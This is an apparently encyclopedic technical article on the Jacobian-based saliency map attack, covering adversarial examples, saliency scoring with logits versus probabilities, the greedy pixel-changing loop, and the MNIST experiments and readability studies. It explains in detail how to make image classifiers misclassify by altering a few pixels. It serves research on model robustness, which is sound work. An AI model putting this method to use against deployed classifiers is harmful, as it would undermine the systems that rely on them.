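# Jacobian saliency map attacks and greedy L0 feature selection

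## Adversarial examples that change only a few features

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) is a method for making a neural network misclassify an input by changing only a few of the input's features. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues introduced it in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (November 2015) and tested it on images of handwritten digits, where a successful attack changed 32 of the 784 pixels on average. The method is greedy. It ranks the features by how much changing each one seems to help, changes the best ones, and repeats until the network outputs the wrong class the attacker chose or the limit on changes is reached.

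### From pixels to probabilities

A classifier takes a list of numbers, called features, and returns one of a fixed set of classes. A 28-by-28-pixel grey-scale image of a digit has 784 features, listed row by row, each giving the brightness of one pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. A neural network processes this list in layers. Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, using weights set during training, and applies a simple non-linear function to the result.

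At the end of the network stand ten raw scores, one for each digit. These are the logits, usually written Z, and they may be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities F by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

Fⱼ = exp(Zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Zₖ)

Suppose the logit for "3" is 5, the logit for "8" is 3, and the other eight are 0. The softmax probabilities are then about 0.84 for "3", 0.11 for "8" and 0.006 for each of the rest, so the classifier labels the image a 3. If the logit for "3" rises to 6 and the others stay the same, the probability of "8" falls to about 0.05, because softmax makes each probability depend on every logit. The derivative of a probability can therefore be quite different from the derivative of the corresponding logit.

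A derivative here is the rate at which one output changes as one feature changes and the others stay fixed. Papernot and colleagues illustrate it with a toy two-input network trained to compute logical AND, so the output should be near 1 only when both inputs round to 1. The network's output is 0.11 at (1, 0.37) but 0.95 at (1, 0.43), where the right answer is still 0 because 0.43 rounds to 0. The derivative with respect to the second input spikes sharply around these points and is small wherever either input is close to 0. A digit classifier with 784 features and ten outputs has 7,840 such derivatives at each image. The attack is named after the Jacobian, the table that holds them.

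### Adversarial examples

The input (1, 0.43) is a miniature adversarial example, an input altered slightly and deliberately so that the network misclassifies it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change, measured by Euclidean length, that would move an image into a chosen class while keeping every pixel within its permitted range. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they approximated it with a standard numerical optimiser. With changes averaging about 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, they got the image-recognition network AlexNet to label a series of unrelated photographs "ostrich". Random noise is much less effective. On handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the images hard to read but still left accuracy at 51%, whereas adversarial changes with a standard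 deviation of about 0.06 reduced it to zero.

An attack is targeted if it must reach one particular wrong class, and non-targeted if any wrong class will do. Non-targeted attacks are easier because the attacker can choose the nearest wrong class, and a digit has nine of them. JSMA in its original form is targeted. It is also a white-box attack, meaning the attacker knows the network's structure and all its weights, and so can compute every derivative exactly. Papernot and colleagues point out that the attacker does not need the training data.

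A year before JSMA, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow optimiser with a single step. Their fast gradient sign method takes the derivative of the training cost with respect to each pixel, keeps only its sign, and moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises the cost. With ε = 0.25 on digits, a softmax classifier with no hidden layers got 99.9% of the altered images wrong, and a deeper network got 89.4% wrong. They explain that if a score is a weighted sum of n features and the weights have average size m, shifting every feature by ε in the favourable direction changes the score by εmn, which can be large when there are many pixels, even if ε is small.

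### Counting features instead of measuring changes

Whether a change to an input is small depends on the distance measure. The L0 distance between two inputs is the number of features that differ, regardless of how much each one differs. The L2 distance is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the L∞ distance is the largest change to any one feature. A limit on either of these restricts how much features can change but not how many can change.

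L0 counts a change in a pixel from 0.50 to 0.51 the same as a change from black to white, so an attacker has good reason to saturate the pixel, that is, to push it to the end of its range. The result is often easy to see. In *SparseFool*, Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018) describe typical sparse perturbations as strong noise on a few pixels, and quite perceptible. But L0 attacks are mainly of interest for reasons other than invisibility. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) treats them as a test of a model's robustness to failed pixels or large local changes to an object, and Modas and colleagues give the example of raindrops reflecting the sun on a stop sign. Papernot and colleagues were thinking of malicious programs, which are harder to alter than images, so an attacker gains from having fewer things to change.

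The arithmetic of Goodfellow and colleagues also shows why a sparse attack's success depends almost entirely on which pixels it changes. If the score is purely linear, shifting all 784 pixels by 0.25 changes it by 196 times the average weight. Moving 32 pixels across their full range changes it by 32 times the average weight of those pixels. To match the dense attack, the 32 pixels would need weights about six times the overall average.

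Papers on these attacks often use three image collections, which differ greatly in their number of features. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits in ten classes, each 28 by 28 pixels, which makes 784 features. Nearly all of its pixels are either ink or blank, so a saturated pixel takes a value that is common in the data. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels, which makes 3,072 features. The competition version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training photographs. Its number of features depends on the size to which a network scales its input. Inception v3 takes images of 299 by 299 pixels with three colour channels, which makes 268,203 features.

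The L0 distance between colour images can be counted in two ways. JSMA treats each colour channel as a separate feature, so a pixel whose red, green and blue values all change adds 3 to the distance. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, count such a pixel as 1, because they argue that an attacker who can change one colour of a pixel but not another is not a meaningful threat. Comparing L0 figures for colour images across papers therefore requires checking which convention each paper uses.

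### Why nobody searches for the best set directly

The ideal L0 attack would find the smallest set of features whose alteration changes the class. One could try every set of one pixel, then every set of two, and so on, but the number of sets grows far too fast. There are

784! / (32! × 752!) ≈ 8.3 × 10⁵⁶

ways to choose 32 pixels out of 784. A computer that tested a billion sets a second would need some 10⁴⁰ years, and it would still have to decide what value each pixel in a set should take.

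The difficulty starts well below 32. In *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues (2024) count 1.6 × 10¹⁰ sets of four pixels in an MNIST image, 2.4 × 10¹² sets of five and 3.2 × 10¹⁴ sets of six, so the fifth and sixth pixels each multiply the work by more than a hundred. They want to prove that no set of a given size can change the class, whereas an attacker looks for one that can. To avoid testing each set separately, they work with larger blocks. If no alteration of a block of 50 pixels can change the class, then neither can any alteration of five pixels inside that block, so one proof covers more than two million sets of five.

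Even with such techniques, exact methods have not got far past six pixels. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest results to date, on small networks that classify digits and small pictures of clothing. The evaluation excluded every image for which a fast attack had found an adversarial example within the pixel budget. With a limit of half an hour per case, the verifier proved 641 of the remaining 740 cases safe against any change of five pixels, and 367 of 646 safe against any change of six. This limitation also matters for attacks, because showing that 32 pixels is the minimum for an image requires proving that no change of 31 pixels would work, which is far beyond current exact methods.

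Modas and colleagues note that minimising the number of changed pixels is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Gradient descent, the usual method for optimisation involving neural networks, does not apply directly either. The L0 distance increases by one as soon as a feature changes and then stays constant however far the feature moves, so, as Carlini and Wagner observe, it has no derivative to follow.

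Greedy selection is the natural way around this problem, and it is exactly optimal when the score is a weighted sum of the features. In that case, the most each feature can contribute within its range does not depend on the other features, so the best set of 32 can be found by sorting the 784 possible contributions and taking the largest. Deng and colleagues use this fact inside their verifier, which uses linear functions in place of the network. A real network is not linear, so a greedy attack recomputes the ranking after each choice. Choosing 32 pixels one at a time, with one fewer candidate at each step, means evaluating 24,592 candidates in total.

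Greedy selection ignores combinations of features. In the AND network, starting from (0, 0), raising either input alone leaves the correct answer at 0, while raising both changes it to 1. A search that judges each input separately therefore has no basis for selecting either one.

### From saliency maps to an attack

The ranking in JSMA comes from *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), in which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman wanted to see which pixels of a photograph a network's classification depended on, a purpose unrelated to attacks. They reasoned that in a weighted sum of pixels, the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. Close to any particular image, a weighted sum approximates a deep network, and its weights are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels. They computed these derivatives in a single backward pass, dropped the signs, and displayed the result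 as a picture, called a saliency map.

The maps carry information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, with a network trained only on class labels, not object positions. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, whose system had learned from positions. They also noted that a large derivative marks a pixel where a small change affects the score a lot, which is most of what an attacker needs to know.

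A saliency map made for viewing can omit the signs of the gradients, but an attacker needs them to know whether to brighten or darken a pixel. A targeted attacker must also consider the other classes, because a pixel that raises the score for "8" is of little use if it raises the score for "3" just as much. Papernot and colleagues therefore kept the signs and built an adversarial saliency map, which scores each feature by its effect on the target class together with its effect on all the other classes.

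"The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings" presents JSMA as a break with earlier gradient attacks and calls it "much more powerful", which is partly fair and partly overstated. The fast gradient sign method differentiates the training cost, a single number, and so obtains one derivative per pixel. With the usual cost function, that derivative is a weighted sum of the ten logit derivatives in the Jacobian, so both methods use the same underlying quantities. JSMA keeps the ten separate, which lets it check a pixel's effect on the target class and on the other classes before choosing it. The larger difference is that JSMA changes the few best features a great deal and leaves the rest alone.

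That step also uses the derivative well outside the conditions under which Simonyan and colleagues had justified it, because their linear approximation holds close to the image and saturating a pixel moves too far from it. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), which counts JSMA among the first methods to find sparse adversarial examples, gives a bound on the resulting error. For one grey-scale pixel, the true change in the classifier's margin (the lead of the correct class over its nearest rival) can differ from the predicted change by up to λ/2, where λ limits how fast the derivative can vary as the pixel moves. If the predicted gain is smaller than that, a gain is not guaranteed. The derivative can also underestimate the effect of a change. In the AND network at (1, 0), the derivative with respect to the second input is close to zero, so a ranking by derivatives would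 put that input near the bottom, even though setting it to 1 changes the output from 0 to 1.

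## How the saliency score ranks features

JSMA computes the Jacobian and then combines each feature's derivatives into one number, the saliency score, which it uses to rank the features. Papernot and colleagues defined the score in terms of the softmax probabilities, but in their experiments they computed it from the logits, which gives a quite different criterion for ranking features.

### Computing the Jacobian

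Papernot and colleagues obtain the Jacobian by working through the network from the input to the output, one layer at a time. Each unit computes

h = f(w · H + b)

where H is the list of the previous layer's values, w holds the unit's weights, b is a constant called the bias, and f is the unit's non-linear function, known as the activation function. The chain rule of calculus then gives the rate at which h changes with a feature xᵢ:

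∂h/∂xᵢ = f′(w · H + b) × (w · ∂H/∂xᵢ)

The factor f′ is the slope of the activation function at the unit's current input, and the bracket after it is a weighted sum of the previous layer's derivatives. At the input layer, the derivative with respect to xᵢ is 1 for xᵢ itself and 0 for every other feature. Starting from these values, the formula gives the derivatives of each hidden layer in turn, up to the class outputs. A white-box attacker knows every quantity in the formula. The network must have no loops. Its activation functions must be differentiable, which training by gradient descent already requires.

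The AND network is small enough to write the result out. It has two hidden units and one output unit, no biases, and the same activation function throughout, the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), whose slope at an output value h is h(1 − h). Its Jacobian has only two entries. The one for the second input is

∂F/∂x₂ = F(1 − F) × [v₁h₁(1 − h₁)w₁ + v₂h₂(1 − h₂)w₂]

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights from x₂ to the two hidden units, and v₁ and v₂ are the weights from the hidden units to the output. With the first input at 1, the jump in output from 0.11 to 0.95 as x₂ moves from 0.37 to 0.43 is an average slope of 14, for an input and an output that both run only from 0 to 1. The factor F(1 − F) helps to explain why such slopes occur only in a narrow band. It is 0.25 when the output is 0.5 and about 0.1 when the output is 0.11, but only 0.001 when the output is 0.001.

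Training also uses the chain rule, but it differentiates the cost with respect to the weights it adjusts, while JSMA holds the weights fixed and differentiates the outputs with respect to the features. Papernot and colleagues call the Jacobian the forward derivative because they propagate derivatives forwards, whereas training propagates them backwards. Both directions multiply the same factors and give the same Jacobian, but a backward calculation needs one pass for each output and a forward one needs one for each feature.

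### The two saliency maps

Let t be the target class. For each feature, alpha is the derivative of the target's output, and beta is the sum of the derivatives of all the other outputs:

αᵢ = ∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ

βᵢ = Σⱼ≠ₜ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ

If the attacker intends to increase features, the saliency map is

S⁺ᵢ = 0 if αᵢ < 0 or βᵢ > 0

S⁺ᵢ = αᵢ × |βᵢ| otherwise

The condition on alpha excludes features whose increase would lower the target's output. The condition on beta excludes features whose increase would raise the sum of the other classes' outputs. A feature that raises one of those outputs can still qualify if it lowers the rest by more in total.

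An attacker who intends to decrease features uses the counterpart

S⁻ᵢ = 0 if αᵢ > 0 or βᵢ < 0

S⁻ᵢ = |αᵢ| × βᵢ otherwise

The map for decreasing features reverses the sign conditions because lowering a feature reverses the effect of every derivative. Darkening a pixel with a negative α raises the target's output. In both maps, every nonzero score equals −αβ.

The saliency score puts all features on one scale by multiplying α, a feature's effect on the target class, by |β|, the size of its combined effect on the other classes. A large effect on the target therefore adds little to the score unless the feature also lowers the other classes. For example, a feature with α = 10 and β = −0.01 scores 0.1, while one with α = 1 and β = −1 scores 1. Papernot and colleagues interpret a high score as a sign that a feature raises the target class, lowers the others significantly, or both, which is too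 broad because a high score requires both effects. Ranking by the difference α − β would reverse the order of the two features, with values of 10.01 and 2.

### Why the attack scores pairs

In practice the digit attack does not score features one at a time. According to Papernot and colleagues, very few single pixels meet both conditions, so the algorithm scores every pair of pixels, adding up their derivatives before it applies the conditions:

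α = α₁ + α₂

β = β₁ + β₂

One pixel can make up for a flaw in another. In an example with two pixels, the first has a target derivative of α = 5, but its derivatives for the other classes sum to β = 0.1, so it narrowly fails the condition that β be negative. The second has α = −0.5 and β = −6. Increasing it would lower the other classes' outputs a great deal, but it fails the condition that α be positive. Each pixel scores zero alone. Together they have α = 4.5 and β = −5.9, which meet both conditions and give a score of 4.5 × 5.9 = 26.55.

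When the brackets are multiplied out, the first pixel's effect on the target times the second pixel's effect on the other classes contributes 30 to the score, and the remaining terms together subtract 3.45. The pair scores well because the first pixel raises the target's output and the second lowers the combined output of the other classes. The attack then increases both pixels, even though increasing the second one alone would lower the target's output.

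Pairing relaxes the conditions on alpha and beta, but it does not solve the problem of features that work only in combination. The rule adds two derivatives, each describing a change in one pixel while the other stays fixed, and never evaluates the network with both pixels changed. In the AND network at (0, 0), both derivatives are small, so their sum is small too. Papernot and colleagues mention using larger groups, but the number of combinations, already the attack's main computational burden, grows with the size of the group.

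### Why the 2015 attack used logits

Papernot and colleagues use logits instead of softmax probabilities. They argue that softmax, by forcing the outputs to sum to one, creates extreme derivatives, which give less accurate information about how the network responds to its inputs. They report better results with logits. Carlini and Wagner, who checked this with Papernot and colleagues, add that the group switched to probabilities when it later tested defensive distillation. Carlini and Wagner call the logit version JSMA-Z and the probability version JSMA-F.

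The extreme derivatives are real, but they do less harm to a ranking than this explanation implies. The derivative of a softmax probability, which Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work out in full, can be arranged as

∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ = Fₜ × (∂Zₜ/∂xᵢ − Σₖ Fₖ ∂Zₖ/∂xᵢ)

where the sum runs over all classes, the target included. On a confidently classified digit the target's probability Fₜ may be below one in a million, and every alpha is then tiny. But Fₜ is the same for every pixel. It shrinks all the alphas by the same factor and leaves their order alone. The ranking breaks down only when the numbers become so small that the computer rounds them to zero, as happens in networks that have undergone defensive distillation at high temperature.

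The bracketed term determines how the features rank. When the current class c holds nearly all the probability, this term is approximately ∂Zₜ/∂xᵢ − ∂Z𝒸/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the target's logit rises relative to the current class's logit as xᵢ increases. The other eight digits have little effect until they gain some probability.

### What changes when the outputs sum to one

The probabilities add up to one for every image, so when a feature changes, their derivatives must add up to zero. Whatever the target gains, the other classes lose:

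αᵢ + βᵢ = 0, and therefore βᵢ = −αᵢ

Substituting this into the score gives

−αᵢβᵢ = αᵢ²

The condition on β is now redundant, because β is negative exactly when α is positive. A feature's score is α², and squaring positive numbers preserves their order, so the increasing map ranks features by the derivative of the target's probability. A pair's score is (α₁ + α₂)², which is largest for the two features with the largest target derivatives, so sorting the features once finds the best pair without a search through all pairs.

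Using probabilities also removes the reason for having pairs, because every pixel with a positive target derivative qualifies on its own. The 2015 example could not occur, since a pixel with a target derivative of 5 would have a beta of −5, not 0.1. Papernot and colleagues note that the two constraints are justified because logits do not sum to one, but later descriptions missed this point. In *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, Wiyatno and Xu (2018) define both maps with probabilities and treat that version as the original. They still explain the use of pairs by saying that the sum over the other classes often disqualifies single pixels, which is true only for logits.

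In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) switched from logits to probabilities, rescaled to keep the derivatives from vanishing, and replaced the product with the difference α − β. Consistent with the algebra, their experiment found that choosing one pixel at a time then did not reduce accuracy compared with choosing pairs. With probabilities, the difference equals 2α, so it too ranks pixels by the target derivative alone.

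The -F version also drops the separate treatment of the ten classes that distinguished JSMA from the fast gradient sign method. The usual training loss for an image labelled t is −log Fₜ, and its derivative with respect to a pixel is −α/Fₜ. Since Fₜ is the same for all pixels, ranking them by the -F score is the same as ranking them by how fast each one lowers the training loss for the target label. The ranking therefore needs only one derivative per pixel instead of the full Jacobian.

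None of this holds for logits. They have no fixed sum, so alpha and beta can take any combination of signs, and both conditions exclude features. Logits also contain information that doesn't affect the classification. In work on explaining classifications, not attacks, Lerma and Lucas show that adding the same quantity to every logit leaves all the probabilities and their derivatives unchanged, even if that quantity varies with the input. The derivatives of the logits do change, and in a digit classifier, if the added quantity has derivative s, alpha shifts by s and beta by 9s. The -Z version can therefore rank an image's pixels differently for two networks that assign identical probabilities to every image. This may also be why so few single pixels qualify, because any tendency for all ten logits to rise or fall together is counted nine times in beta.

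The -Z version can reject useful pixels as well as accept poor ones. Carlini and Wagner describe a pixel that would raise the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15. The attack rejects this pixel because beta is positive, even though the least likely class may remain practically impossible after the change. They write that the attack treats all changes "as being of equal importance", and they find it perhaps surprising that it works even on ordinary networks.

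The opposite error is to accept a pixel that lowers the target's probability. Take again the image with probabilities of 0.84 for "3", 0.11 for "8" and 0.006 for each other digit, and let "8" be the target. Suppose that brightening some pixel raises the logit for "8" at rate 1 and the logit for "3" at rate 3, and lowers the other eight at rate 1 each. Then α = 1 and β = 3 − 8 = −5, so the pixel qualifies with a score of 5. But the probability of "8" falls at a rate of about 0.18, because the logit for "3" rises faster and the other eight digits have almost no probability to lose. *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (Combey, Loison and colleagues, 2020) points out that the logit conditions do not guarantee a rise in the target's probability, and proposes weighting each class's derivative by its probability.

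### How much the choice matters in practice

Wiyatno and Xu compared the -F and -Z versions of JSMA on networks distilled at T = 1, meaning that each was trained on another network's probabilities without raising the temperature. Distillation at this temperature gives no protection, and they found that JSMA performed much as it did on ordinary networks. They attacked every correctly classified test image, saturated each chosen pixel, and set no limit on the number of changes. On MNIST, the increasing versions of both attacks always succeeded, but -F changed 17.9 pixels on average and -Z changed 52.0. The gap was similar on Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale images of clothing) and CIFAR-10.

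| Average number of features changed | Increasing, -F | Increasing, -Z | Decreasing, -F | Decreasing, -Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 17.9 | 52.0 | 16.9 | 44.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 17.5 | 45.1 | 32.3 | 88.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 15.5 | 42.2 | 19.3 | 54.3 |

These averages include only the target class that needed the fewest steps for each image, so they understate how much an attacker with a fixed target would have to change.

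Other measurements cast doubt on the size of the gap. Carlini and Wagner ran both versions on the first 1,000 MNIST test images with an ordinary network. For the easiest target, -F changed 17 pixels and -Z changed 20. The -F figure matches Wiyatno and Xu's, but the -Z figure is less than half of theirs. The gap widened with harder targets, to 45 pixels for -F against 56 for -Z with a randomly chosen class, and 100 against 180 with the hardest.

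The -F figures also vary. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019), again counting only the easiest target, reports 34.8 pixels for the increasing -F version on an undistilled MNIST network, nearly double the number from the year before. On Fashion-MNIST it reports 93.1, about twice the 2018 figure for -Z. All the MNIST results still favour probabilities, but the margin could be anywhere from slight to threefold.

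On CIFAR-10 the two comparisons contradict each other. Carlini and Wagner found that -F needed more changes than -Z: 25 versus 20 for the easiest target, and 110 versus 58 for a random one. The algebra doesn't show which result is more typical. It does show that -F picks the pixels that raise the target's probability fastest at the current image, and these may not be the pixels that raise it most once they are saturated.

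## The search loop and the first tests on handwritten digits

Changing one pair of pixels is rarely enough to change a digit's class, so JSMA works in a loop. In each round, it changes the pair with the highest saliency score, then scores the remaining pixels again on the altered image. In the main 2015 experiment, a successful attack took about 16 rounds on average.

### One round at a time

The attack starts with an image, a target class and a search set that contains all 784 pixels. Each round has five steps:

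1. Compute the Jacobian at the current image.
2. Score every pair of pixels in the search set and choose the highest.
3. Add a fixed amount θ to both pixels, keeping their values between 0 and 1.
4. Remove either pixel from the search set if it is now at 0 or 1.
5. Classify the new image.

The loop stops when the network outputs the target class, the number of rounds reaches a limit, or the search set is empty. The 2015 pseudocode by Papernot and colleagues doesn't cover the case where pixels remain but no pair meets the conditions on alpha and beta. The software library described in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) ends the attack in that case too. The library also excludes pixels that start at their maximum. The 2015 pseudocode does not, so the attack can waste half a round on a pixel that is already full ink.

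The step size θ was +1 in the main experiment, which takes any chosen pixel to its maximum in a single step and so removes it from the search set. Papernot and colleagues chose this value because smaller steps changed more pixels, and they wanted to change as few as possible. However, smaller steps make the overall change smaller in Euclidean length. Wiyatno and Xu measured this trade-off on MNIST with a variant that also chooses its own target and direction. With full steps, it changed 14.9 pixels on average, and the change had a length of 3.04. With steps of 0.1 and a cap of 0.5 on each pixel's total change, it changed 31.5 pixels, but the length fell to 1.71.

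The distortion limit Υ is the largest percentage of pixels that the attack may change. Each round changes two pixels, so the limit sets the number of rounds:

maximum rounds = ⌊784 × Υ / (2 × 100)⌋

For Υ = 14.5, the expression inside the brackets is 56.84. Rounding down gives 56 iterations, or 112 pixels, which is 14.29% of the image.

This formula limits the number of rounds, not the number of pixels changed, which matters when θ is small. At θ = 0.1, 56 rounds allow 112 steps of 0.1, enough to take only 11 blank pixels to full ink. The toolbox instead counts the distinct pixels changed, so the same nominal limit allows a far larger total change when θ is small.

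### Where the loop can go wrong

With θ = +1, the loop uses local slopes to predict the effect of full jumps. Research on graph classifiers, whose inputs are items joined by links, addresses this problem directly because a link is either present or absent. *EvA* (2025) points out that adding a link can raise the loss even when the derivative predicts a fall, and that two links that would each raise the loss separately can lower it together. *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (2019) argues that JSMA has this weakness on features that can only be 0 or 1, and that it succeeds on images partly because pixel values are continuous. That contrast is weaker for the 2015 attack, which skips all the values between 0 and 1 and so moves a blank MNIST pixel just as far as a yes/no feature.

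Recomputing the Jacobian limits the damage, because each round uses the slopes at the current image, but it does not undo a bad choice. Once a pixel is saturated, it leaves the search set, so if changing it lowers the target's output, later rounds must change more pixels to compensate. A pixel that helped early on may also become unnecessary after others have changed, but it stays changed and counts towards the total. Even the last pair may include an unnecessary pixel, since the attack checks the class only after changing both. Papernot and colleagues describe the procedure as a best-first search "without backtracking". The number of pixels it changes is therefore an upper bound on the number an image requires, and may be well above it.

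### The 270,000 attempts

The attacked network was a version of LeNet, an early design for reading digits. It had two convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, and a hidden layer of 500 units. It classified 99.41% of the MNIST test images correctly.

Papernot and colleagues first attacked ten images, one of each digit, with no limit on how many pixels the attack could change. It succeeded for all 90 pairs of original and target digits, changing between 2 and 108 pixels. They also ran the attack on a blank image, which produced recognisable drawings of the target digit for 0, 2, 3 and 5. They took this as a sign that the saliency map finds features relevant to a class, which seems right. But it also means that the attack sometimes draws part of the target digit, so the altered image may no longer clearly show the original.

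The main experiment used 10,000 images from each of the training, validation and test sets. With nine targets for each image, that made 270,000 attempts, all with θ = +1 and a limit of 14.5%. The attack reached its target in 97.10% of them. Successful attacks changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32. The success rate was 97.05% on both training and test images, so the network was no more resistant on images it had been trained on. These rates are for one network, and the same attack succeeded less often in later tests on a more accurate network.

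Papernot and colleagues chose the 14.5% limit after finding that higher limits hardly raised the success rate. They also report an average distortion of 4.44% over all attempts, including failures. This average does not quite fit their other figures, because the failed attempts would have had to change about 18.5% of the pixels on average, more than the limit allowed.

Decreasing pixel intensities worked much less well, succeeding in 64.7% of 9,000 attempts. The successful attacks changed slightly fewer pixels, 3.62% on average, but this figure is misleading because it excludes the failed attempts. If every failed attempt changed as many pixels as the limit allowed, the average over all attempts would be about 7.4%.

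Papernot and colleagues suggest that removing ink leaves less information in the image, making any class harder for the network to recognise. A simpler explanation is that most pixels in an MNIST image are already blank and cannot be decreased, so the attack can erase strokes but not add the ones the target digit needs. The low success rate also depends on how the target is chosen. When Wiyatno and Xu set no limit and counted only the easiest target for each image, decreasing pixels succeeded on 99.1% of MNIST images with logits and on all of them with probabilities.

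### Why some digits are harder to reach

The success rate varied with both the original digit and the target. Attacks starting from 0, 2 or 8 were relatively hard, and those starting from 1, 7 or 9 were easy. Among the targets, 1 and 7 were very hard to reach, while 0, 8 and 9 were easy. Pairs with low success rates also needed more pixels when the attack succeeded. Wiyatno and Xu cite the 2015 paper for the claim that a 1 is hard to turn into anything except a 7, which is nearly the opposite of these results.

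To find out why, Papernot and colleagues tracked the class probabilities during the attacks. For the harder pairs, the attack had to change more pixels before the image left its original class. After that, the number of additional pixels needed to reach the target was about the same for all pairs. They link the difference to the network's greater confidence in some digits than in others.

The same image is harder to turn into a 1 than into a 9, probably because this version of the attack could only add ink. It can turn a 1 into an 8 by adding strokes, but turning an 8 into a 1 would mean removing them. This would also explain why 1 and 7, which have few strokes, are easy to start from and hard to reach. Confidence in the original digit may explain why some digits are hard to start from, but it cannot explain why the same image is harder to turn into some digits than others.

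### Hardness and adversarial distance

A success rate depends on the distortion limit, so Papernot and colleagues defined a measure that combines results from several limits. The hardness of going from source class s to target class t is

H(s, t) = ∫ ε(s, t, τ) dτ

where τ is the success rate and ε is the average distortion at that success rate. In practice, they ran the attack with nine limits, from 0.3% to 38.3% of the pixels, using 9,000 adversarial images for each. Every limit gives one point on a graph of distortion against success rate, and the hardness is the area under the line that joins the points. If the success rate rises from 40% to 90% while the average distortion rises from 2% to 4%, that stretch adds 0.5 × 3% = 1.5% to the hardness.

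The measure is flawed because attacks that never succeed add nothing to the area. Suppose attacks on one pair of classes reach 100% success at a constant distortion of 3%, while attacks on another need 4% distortion and reach only 50% success. The hardness values are 3% and 2%, so the second pair counts as easier even though its attacks change more pixels and fail half the time. The effect was probably small on MNIST, where nearly all attacks succeeded, but it could be large on a network that resists the attack.

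Hardness also requires running the attack many times. For a defender who wants a prediction in advance, Papernot and colleagues proposed the adversarial distance between an image X and a target t:

A(X, t) = 1 − (number of features with a nonzero saliency score) / M

where M is the total number of features. If 196 of the 784 pixels have a nonzero score, the distance is 0.75. A value near 1 means that few pixels qualify, and so the attack should be hard. The calculation needs only the saliency map from the first round. In their test they counted pairs of pixels, as the attack itself does, and averaged the distances over 1,000 images. The resulting grid of class pairs looked much like the hardness grid. They called the formula empirically well-founded on the strength of this visual comparison, which is thin support for using it on individual images.

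There are also reasons to expect the adversarial distance to fail. It depends on how many pixels qualify, not on how much each one helps, and an attack that needs 32 good pixels gains little from hundreds of weak ones. Because the distance is computed from logits, it can also differ between two networks that give every image the same probabilities. Papernot and colleagues suggest using the smallest adversarial distance over a large set of images and targets as a robustness score for a whole network, and this score has the same problem.

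### What people could still read

An adversarial digit counts as a mistake by the network only if people still see the original digit. Papernot and colleagues tested this with 349 participants recruited through Mechanical Turk, asking them whether each image showed a digit and, if so, which one. One group of 74 saw unaltered images, another of 184 saw images with varying numbers of saturated pixels, and a third of 203 saw images with varying values of θ. These groups add up to 461, so some people presumably took part more than once.

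Participants named 95.3% of the unaltered digits correctly. They named about 90% correctly when up to 14.29% of the pixels had been changed, and only 71% above that. The 14.29% boundary is the attack's own limit of 112 pixels, not a measured threshold for human recognition. The study sorted images into five ranges of distortion, and the highest ran from 14.29% to 100%, so recognition could have dropped anywhere within it. No image in the main experiment exceeded the limit, so the relevant result for those images is the fall from 95.3% to about 90%, which roughly doubles the error rate.

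These answers do not establish the 2015 paper's conclusion that "humans cannot perceive the perturbation". Participants said which digit they saw, not whether the image looked altered, and people can easily read a digit covered in specks. Papernot and colleagues noticed that the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels was always larger in adversarial images than in ordinary ones, so a short program could have detected the altered digits.

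Smaller steps made the digits easier to read. With θ between −0.7 and +0.7, people did about as well as on unaltered images, and at −1 and +1 they were right about 90% of the time. An attacker who wants the digit to stay readable may therefore prefer smaller steps, though they require changing more pixels.

A later study supports the claim about readability but not the use of pixel counts to guarantee it. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, ran JSMA on 75 digits against a network trained to resist adversarial examples, and the attack succeeded on 68. One of the researchers also edited the same digits by hand, trying to fool both people and the network by changing as few pixels as possible. Separate groups of participants then named the digits.

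| Study | Images | Pixels changed | Named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues | Unaltered | None | 95.3% |
| Papernot and colleagues | JSMA, within the limit | Up to 14.29% | 90% |
| Papernot and colleagues | JSMA, above the limit | Over 14.29% | 71% |
| Sharif and colleagues | Unaltered | None | 95% |
| Sharif and colleagues | JSMA | 4.90% on average | 97% |
| Sharif and colleagues | Edited by hand | 4.48% on average | 3% |

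People read nearly all of the JSMA images and almost none of the hand-edited ones, though both had about the same number of changed pixels. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020), which Papernot co-wrote, reports a similar result with an automated method. The method finds a similar-looking training image of a different digit, aligns the two, and copies over some of the differences. In 55 of 100 cases, at least 70% of the people who judged the image agreed on a new digit. If an edit really has changed the digit, a network that answers with the new one is right. The successful edits changed 25.9 pixels on average, fewer than a typical JSMA attack.

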